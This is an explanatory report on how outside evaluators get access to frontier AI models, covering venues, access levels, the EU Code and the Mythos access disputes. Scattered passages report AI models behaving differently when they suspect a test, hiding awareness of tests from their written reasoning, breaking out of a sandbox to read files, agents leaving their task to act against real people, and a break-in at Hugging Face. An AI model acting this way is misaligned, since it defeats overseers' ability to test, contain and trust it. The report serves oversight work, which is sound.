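# Where to run an outside evaluation of an AI model: access, law and choice of venue

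## What an outside test needs and where it can be run

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test by a person or body that did not build the model, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a contractor. The developer, the company that built the model (the "provider" in EU law), runs its own tests, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, based on the record of other industries, that outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself.

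Every outside test has to bring together a model, a set of questions or tasks, and the people who run them. If anyone may download the model, the evaluator can copy it onto its own computers and run the test there. Many of the most capable commercial models can't be downloaded, so one side has to give something up. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the training data for its next model. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator, it risks the leak or theft of its most valuable property. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind announcement (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes this as the trade-off that high-stakes outside tests have historically required.

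In practice, developers have mostly not given outside evaluators copies of their models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in order to keep a test secret. Most of these researchers work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes software for the alternative they propose, so they have a reason to present the older options as unworkable. Still, a single counterexample would refute their claim. They add that some evaluators do receive such copies for other purposes, such as probing the model's internal activity. These evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees.

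### The model, the test and the software around it

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model, so a person who copied the weights of Claude or Gemini could run the model on rented hardware, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep it indefinitely. Most users never have the weights. With API (application programming interface) access, a user sends inputs to a model on the developer's servers and gets outputs back, while the weights stay on those servers. For example, a programmer's website might send a customer's question to the model and show the reply.

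Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For example, the evaluator can ask how to culture a bacterium and read the reply. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, so the evaluator might notice that a correct answer was almost as likely as the refusal the model gave. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and internal activity, and lets the evaluator train the model further, for example to remove the refusals and ask again.

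*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds an arrangement called de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This lets a developer allow a very deep test while keeping control of the weights.

The evaluator usually needs to protect a private test set, which is a set of questions kept secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with the US government's testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale kept the data private because models overfit to tests that circulate widely.

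This secrecy guards against contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that the inflation grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model. The effect of size matters because large models are often the ones most worth testing.

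Sending a question through an API contaminates a test only if the developer keeps the question and trains on it. Developers can promise by contract not to log an evaluator's prompts. Isaac and colleagues maintain that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential. That may well be true, but neither an evaluator nor a reader of the results can check it from outside.

The harness is the software that feeds prompts to the model, supplies tools, manages memory and scores the answers. Changing the harness can change the result. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the first joint test by the American and British government institutes, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on biology research questions but beat them in some cases once the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. The harness can be as secret as the questions, because the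 scoring code shows what the evaluator counts as a dangerous answer.

### What cannot move, and who guards it

Developers guard weights because they are expensive to make and could be misused. Even partial access can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, as Carlini and colleagues (2024), cited by Charnock and colleagues, showed using word probabilities from a model. Governments can also limit access. The White House temporarily restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

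The evaluator has two reasons to keep its questions private. One is to prevent contamination, which only requires keeping the questions out of training data. The other applies to tests of dangerous knowledge. A good question about altering a pathogen may teach something to a reader who would misuse it, and a security service that helped write the test may have classified the test. Classified questions must not reach anyone without clearance, including the developer's engineers.

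Some tests need data that belong to neither side. A hospital may want to know whether a model reads its scans correctly, but privacy law can prevent it from sending the scans to the developer. MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests medical models on data that never leave the hospital. Public agencies have similar concerns about their own networks. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* reported that when Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, one open question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems through the model.

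Moving people can be as hard as moving files. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States (a "deemed export"). A French tester may therefore be unable to see material that an American colleague can. Tlaie and Farrell also expect governments to regard foreign evaluators on their soil as an intrusion on sovereignty and to fear espionage.

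That leaves the developer's internal documents, such as training records, the results of its own tests and descriptions of its safeguards. An evaluator often needs these to interpret a score. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish them because some would help malicious actors and some are commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic does show many of them to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's staff still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Charnock and colleagues also worry that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

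### Five venues

A venue is the computers, premises and jurisdiction in which a test runs. The table compares five venues. One is the secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

| Venue | What travels | Who can see what | Who can switch the test off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's interface (API) | Questions go to the developer; answers come back | The developer can see questions and answers; the evaluator sees outputs and any internal signals on offer | The developer |
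| The developer's premises | The evaluator's staff, usually with their questions | The evaluator sees whatever internals and documents the developer opens; the developer can see what runs on its machines | The developer |
| The evaluator's machines | The weights and the code that runs them | The evaluator sees everything; the developer sees only what the evaluator reports | The evaluator |
| A secure enclave | Weights and questions, both encrypted, to a shared machine | Neither side sees the other's property; one or both receive the result, as they agreed beforehand | The party that launched the enclave |
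| The site of restricted data | The model, to the data | The data holder sees data and answers, and the weights too unless something hides them; the developer sees the scores it is sent | The data holder |

These are the usual arrangements, but a contract can change them. A test can also combine venues. For example, MedPerf has tested encrypted medical-imaging models inside an enclave, which protects the model's owner as well as the patients. The enclave is the newest of the five venues for commercial language models. Google announced its trial, with the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in August 2026.

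A test through the developer's interface lasts only as long as the developer consents, and covers only the versions the developer chooses. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September 2026 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The British institute, which had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not receive 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard. An evaluator that held the weights could repeat its test at any time, but only on the version it held. Trask and colleagues give the party that launches an enclave only one privilege, the power to turn the machine off, so the two sides have a reason to negotiate over who launches it.

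Tlaie and Farrell prefer testing on the developer's premises for security reasons, because sensitive material never leaves and the evaluator can still have deep access. But in 2025 they judged this unfeasible for now, since AI has no international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and they suggested voluntary visits as a stopgap. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic, a generous form of voluntary visit. But METR and Anthropic are both American organisations, so their agreement doesn't solve the harder problem of admitting a foreign evaluator.

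### The bodies that do the testing

Seven organisations recur in the rest of the subject, four of them public bodies in Europe and the United States.

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* puts its tally at 22 models and 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or carry out illicit tasks.
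- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so earlier documents carry the earlier name.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.
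- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties on models with systemic risk became enforceable on 2 August 2026, and the Commission said that it would request access to models where necessary.
- METR works inside OpenAI as well as Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes two METR assessments there, one of alignment (whether a model does what it should) and one of monitoring.
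- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. In Google's enclave trial its staff encrypted the test prompts and judged the model's answers.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in the same trial with its own private prompts, which probed for content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

### A European evaluator and a closed American model

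Suppose a public institute in an EU country has written a biology test of several hundred questions about growing, altering and handling dangerous pathogens. Specialists drafted the questions, and no model has been exposed to them. The institute wants to know how much a new American model would help a person with bad intentions and little training. The model is closed, meaning the developer sells API access but does not share the weights.

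The public API is the obvious place to start, but the developer would receive every question in readable form. The commercial version would probably also refuse many of the questions, so the score would partly measure its filters. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on released products can hide what the underlying model can do.

If the institute asked for the weights instead, its questions would be safe, but the developer would have good reason to refuse, and the US government may also have a say. The institute could send staff to California, but their nationality might limit what they may see, and the questions would still run on the developer's computers. An enclave would hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the institute, provided that both sides trust the enclave and the developer agrees to load this model into it. If the questions are classified,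 the institute may have to insist that the model come to its own secure site, which would again require the developer to risk exposing the weights.

The institute is hypothetical, but ENISA had a similar experience. Anthropic proposed access to Mythos in late May 2026. Months of argument followed over its type and scope, the White House restrictions complicated the talks, and the Commission confirmed only in September that testing was under way. Clubic reports that the agency waited only about a week for GPT-6 Astra after the model's launch on 3 September, so European evaluators do not always face a long delay in getting access to an American model. ENISA also had the European Commission negotiating for it and 30 members of the European Parliament pressing for access. A national institute may have neither, and if its questions leaked, it would have to rewrite the test.

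## Deciding how much access the test requires

The European institute in the example should work out what its testers need to see before it chooses a venue. A standard API returns only outputs, so a test that depends on the model's internal activity can't be run through one. If the institute picked the venue first, it would have to limit its test to what that venue allowed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, follows the same order. It first lists the model versions that outside evaluators should be able to test after release, then lets the developer provide them through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or as a public download.

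How much access a test requires depends on the claim being tested. Too little access can make a reassuring result worthless, but each additional kind gives the developer more to protect.

### What four common claims require

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. A refusal can hide what the model can do, so the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the surrounding filters switched off. Reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, can also show whether the model gave a poor answer because it lacked the ability or because it underperformed on purpose. According to Charnock and colleagues, fine-tuning (further training, here on examples the evaluator chooses) gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

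A developer may instead claim that its safeguards stop users from reaching the knowledge the model has. To test this, the evaluator has to attack the product as customers will receive it. One successful attack disproves the claim, and the public API may be enough to find one. Supporting the claim is harder, because a failed attack may only mean that the attacker lacked skill or time. Evaluators can search for weak points more systematically if they know how the filters work and what score each filter gives a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with filter scores and descriptions of known weaknesses.

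Other claims are about how the model behaves, for example that it acts the same whether or not it suspects it is being tested. Outputs alone can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. The evaluator has to change the model's suspicion, by editing its chain of thought or intervening in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text), and see whether its behaviour changes.

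To check whether the company's own safety report is sound, an evaluator needs documents more than model access, though it also needs enough access to repeat some of the tests. The evaluator needs to know which version the company tested, how many times it ran each test, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities and what the transcripts show. A company that reports only results with safeguards on can make its model look safer than it would be after a successful attack. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not verify this without seeing those results.

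### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people often lump together as "access": access to the model, information about it, and time.

At the lowest level of model access, evaluators have no access before release and can test only the commercial product. The deeper levels are black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own examples counts as grey-box access. White-box access adds control over the loss function, the formula that determines what training rewards, and access to the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result.

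Grey-box access includes word probabilities, called log-probabilities, which are especially useful for studying rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 300). With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear.

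Information covers the training data, the developer's deployment set-up, its own tests and its safety measures. The taxonomy defines minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For training data, minimal disclosure would cover which topics the developer excluded and which dual-use topics (those useful for both legitimate research and weapons) it included. Substantial disclosure would add the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. Comprehensive disclosure would add the composition of the dataset and allow controlled searches of it.

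Evaluators get anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 business days. With three weeks or less, they usually can't design new methods or repeat failed runs, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But a large file of internal documents is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week. Some gaps can't be filled this way. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find through outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

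Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs; chain of thought; snapshots from different stages of training; helpful-only versions; a switch for the filters | Unfiltered fine-tuning; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and raw word scores (logits); fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
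| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics; the document describing intended behaviour; subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected the data and protected the process |
| Deployment | Standing instructions (system prompt); the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data connections; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
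| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones, and about the methods for drawing out abilities | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of the filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety datasets; rules on employees' access |
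| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They describe AL1 as offering "minimal time", too little to repeat tests or design new ones, but their table gives it the same 20 business days as AL2.

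### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk, such as the risk of helping someone carry out a biological attack. For tests before release, Appendix 3.5 of the Code says signatories "will provide independent external evaluators with adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The Commission's power to demand access comes from the Act itself.

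Appendix 3.4 lists what "adequate" access can include: "model activations, gradients, logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)", chains of thought, and the model versions with the fewest safety measures, all "as appropriate". The evaluator should also get relevant information such as the system prompt, training data and past test results. The appendix gives 20 business days or more as an example of enough time for most risks and kinds of test.

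A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the full risk assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under a separate provision, Measure 3.5, developers should give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. Developers may not train on the evaluators' inputs or outputs without permission, and may delay publication of the findings for at most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

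Much in these provisions depends on the meaning of "appropriate". The Code's glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety and Security Chapter*, defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

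AL1 may be too low a minimum for the most capable models. The glossary defines best practice by what developers accept as best, so if they all gave poor access, best practice would be poor too. Under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This suggests that AL2 should be the usual standard.

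AL3 is harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues consider full access to activations and gradients to be beyond the state of the art, but Appendix 3.4 lists both among the things an evaluator may need. An evaluator could cite that list in a negotiation, and the developer could reply that the words "as appropriate" leave the question open.

### How long evaluators have had

Most published testing times are shorter than the Code's 20 business days. The figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles quotes from the developers' and evaluators' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so an evaluator who needs an exact figure should check the original report.

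| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

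These periods don't all measure the same thing. For example, METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. The figures may not be typical either, because many developers don't publish testing times. Still, every period in the table is shorter than 20 business days, and UK AISI had only three days with Opus 4.6, so these tests would be too short to qualify even for AL1.

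A short testing period matters less if the evaluator already has its tests ready. Eight days may be plenty of time to run an existing set of biology questions on a new model, but not to write a new set. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Readers at least knew that Apollo had reached no conclusion, whereas a rushed test that found nothing might have reassured them without good reason.

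### How a shallow test can miss a danger

Suppose the European institute puts 300 biology questions to the public version of a model. The model refuses 240 and gives harmless answers to the other 60, so the institute reports that it found no dangerous help. Then the developer supplies a helpful-only version with the filters off, which answers 200 of the same questions correctly. The first test measured the safeguards, though it appeared to measure the model's knowledge. Anyone who got around the safeguards could use that knowledge.

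A helpful-only version won't solve the problem if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions, those taken without the user's knowledge, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Under a hypothetical limit of 20%, o3 would have passed on its ordinary behaviour and failed with the remarks removed.

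Reading the chain of thought will catch some evaluation awareness, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic studied the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. An outside evaluator with access only to the text would have missed most of it.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators testing for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, need access to more than the model's outputs. It asks for the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to activations. It also wants evaluators to be able to suppress internal patterns associated with suspicion. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which somewhat increased certain kinds of bad behaviour. Apollo proposes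 that outsiders get functionally the same access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

Apollo carries out these evaluations and AVERI promotes outside audits, so both have an interest in deeper access. Their evidence supports some requests better than others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, but not a copy of its weights. The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's figures, which could be wrong because they come from tools that estimate what a model is representing internally. But even if the true rate for Mythos Preview were half the reported 6.5%, most of the awareness would still not appear in the written reasoning.

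### The risks of deeper access

Developers' two main objections to giving outsiders more access are the risk of leaks and the staff time it takes. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and access its filters can learn how to defeat its safeguards, and the developer then has to trust the evaluator to keep the method secret. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

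Access takes staff time because somebody at the company has to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release. A longer test can also delay the release, or the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluator has tested the wrong version.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can run the deeper tests on their own servers, use temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and appoint one person to deal with the evaluator. I think this answers the worry about stolen weights better than the worry about staff time. Meta had handed out files, and a researcher who could only send instructions to Meta's servers would have had no file to post. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the precautions take skilled staff to set up. Apollo's proposal of equal access would reduce that work somewhat, because the developer would mostly be opening up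 tools it had already built for itself.

A developer also needs to know which risks come with which kind of access. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, offer a matrix of these risks. Each row is a kind of access, such as querying the model or seeing its training data, and the columns are seven security risks plus "weaponisation", the use of the model to cause real harm. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Google supported the project.

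A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. Medium means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

Take the row for reading a model's internals, which covers both weights and activations:

- Model theft is high, because someone could copy out the weights.
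- Accidental exposure is also high, since a badly configured storage account could make a weights file public.
- Reconstructing the model's abilities, bypassing its safeguards, weaponisation and stolen login details are all medium. For example, knowledge of the internals helps an attacker aim at a particular safeguard.
- Manipulating the model doesn't apply, because the evaluator can read but not change anything. The matrix also gives no rating for access that continues after the test should have ended.

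The row is probably too coarse for Apollo's purposes. An evaluator looking for hidden suspicion may need activations but not weights. If the developer's servers return only activations, the evaluator holds no weights file that could be stolen or misplaced, and the developer would face mainly the medium risks. Technical arrangements such as secure enclaves can reduce the risks further.

The two frameworks differ most on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues treat it as a form of write access to the model's internals, their most dangerous category, with high ratings for manipulation, safeguard bypass, weaponisation and lingering access. The disagreement is smaller if the evaluator fine-tunes an isolated copy that the developer later deletes, because changes to that copy can't affect customers.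 Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated fine-tuning as a safeguard. The copy could still give its users dangerous help, so the developer would need to control who could use it.

For its biology test, the institute could reasonably ask for a helpful-only version with the filters off, the raw chain of thought, log-probabilities, fine-tuning on an isolated copy and at least 20 business days. It would not need to read the weights. If it also wanted to check whether the model was holding back because it detected signs of a test, it would need to request activations too.

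## Getting access by agreement with the developer

Once the institute has listed its requests, it has to persuade the developer to grant them. The European Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but most evaluators can only ask. Even UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

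The two sides usually sign a memorandum of understanding or a contract. A memorandum sets out what each side intends to do, and usually neither can enforce it in court. A contract is enforceable, so it suits promises that would cause serious harm if broken, such as keeping test questions secret.

In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

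### What the agreement has to settle

The institute and the developer need to agree on the exact version of the model to be tested, because developers keep changing a model until release. For example, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's results may overstate what the released model can do. If the early version had been weaker, the test might have missed a dangerous ability in the released model. The institute could ask the developer to name the version in writing and to report any later changes.

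The evaluator and developer also need to agree on which safeguards will be on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the document describing the model and its tests, says that outside evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Both models took over the network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

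The institute should get its 20 business days in writing, with extra time if the developer changes the model version during the evaluation. It may also have to build its test long before it knows whether it will get access to the model. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy test, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

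Confidentiality terms have to cover the developer's unreleased models and filters as well as the institute's questions. Developers also usually want to read a report before the public does, to correct mistakes and remove secrets. The institute can reasonably allow this, but it should refuse the developer a veto and set a deadline, such as the EU Code's limit of 30 business days. A government evaluator may also stop publishing for its own reasons. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the American centre has stopped publishing safety assessments, lacks a permanent head and has staff reporting informally to a White House office. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so these details need confirmation from a better source.

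Finally, tests can go wrong and harm other people. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone outside their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened the agents' internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). For tests like these, the agreement should specify who can stop a run and how soon each side must tell the other about an incident.

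### Why developers agree

Outside testers can give a developer expertise that it would struggle to build alone. AISI designed Zero Energy with the help of the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its defences. Outside testers also notice things the developer would want to know. While testing Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment for the test) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and published an account of it.

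Some "voluntary" access also helps developers comply with the law. Anthropic brings in outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet California's AI transparency law and the EU Code. Other developers may hope to avoid stricter rules, since a company that expects compulsory checks has a reason to volunteer for milder ones. CAISI announced its May agreements a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering clearance of new models before release, though the companies had probably been negotiating for longer than that.

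Public pressure probably contributed to OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California sued the company around the time of the announcement. OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

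The agreements allow much more than querying a finished model. According to ITPro, evaluators can access saved versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible, depending on the test. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. OpenAI therefore gets help with its own engineering as well as a public sign of good faith.

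None of these benefits entitles the evaluator to access the developer's next model. In September 2026, for example, UK AISI apparently lost early access to Anthropic's models for several weeks.

### Mythos and the British and European evaluators

Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Mythos Preview generally available, because it was so much more capable than earlier models. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. UK AISI tested it that month, and it became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No EU body had access. OpenAI offered the European Commission one of its models in May, and Anthropic began talks with ENISA about Mythos at the end of that month.

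The US government became more involved in June, when it temporarily blocked foreign users from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The British institute could still get new models, and Anthropic included the institute's cyber tests in its July system card for Opus 5.

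Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ENISA started testing the older Mythos 5 the same week.

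OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release on 3 September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

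The restriction did not last long. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced UK AISI would keep its early access after several weeks of work with the US government and the developers. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He also said AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the government didn't list every model it had received.

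Both American companies have since given UK AISI new models before release. AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reported OpenAI's statement that AISI had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in mid-November. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models too.

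### What is on the record

The central claim about Mythos 5.1 first came from unnamed sources in the Financial Times, as *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out. It now has better support. In a letter published in September, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the time of release that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Anthropic also confirms in its system card that METR tested the model, which supports the claim that American organisations had access, although METR is a non-profit and not the American counterpart of AISI.

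The evidence for a White House request is weaker. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both anonymous, and neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. But Narayan said publicly that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access. That work took weeks, which suggests that someone had threatened the access.

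| Model and date (2026) | UK AISI's access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested | AISI's published results |
| Opus 5, July | Tested | System card from Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | None at release | AISI's letter, in The Tribune |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested before release | Cabinet Office, in ITPro |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly withheld until US officials had tested them | Politico's unnamed sources, in Kelly |
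| Gemini 4 Argon, 12 October | Testing under way | Narayan's speech, in The Indian Express |
| Mythos 5.2, November | Tested before release | Help Net Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Tested before release | OpenAI, in TRT Haber |

### Competing explanations

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. It gave AISI no explanation either, according to Bloomberg's reporting in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (NDTV Profit).

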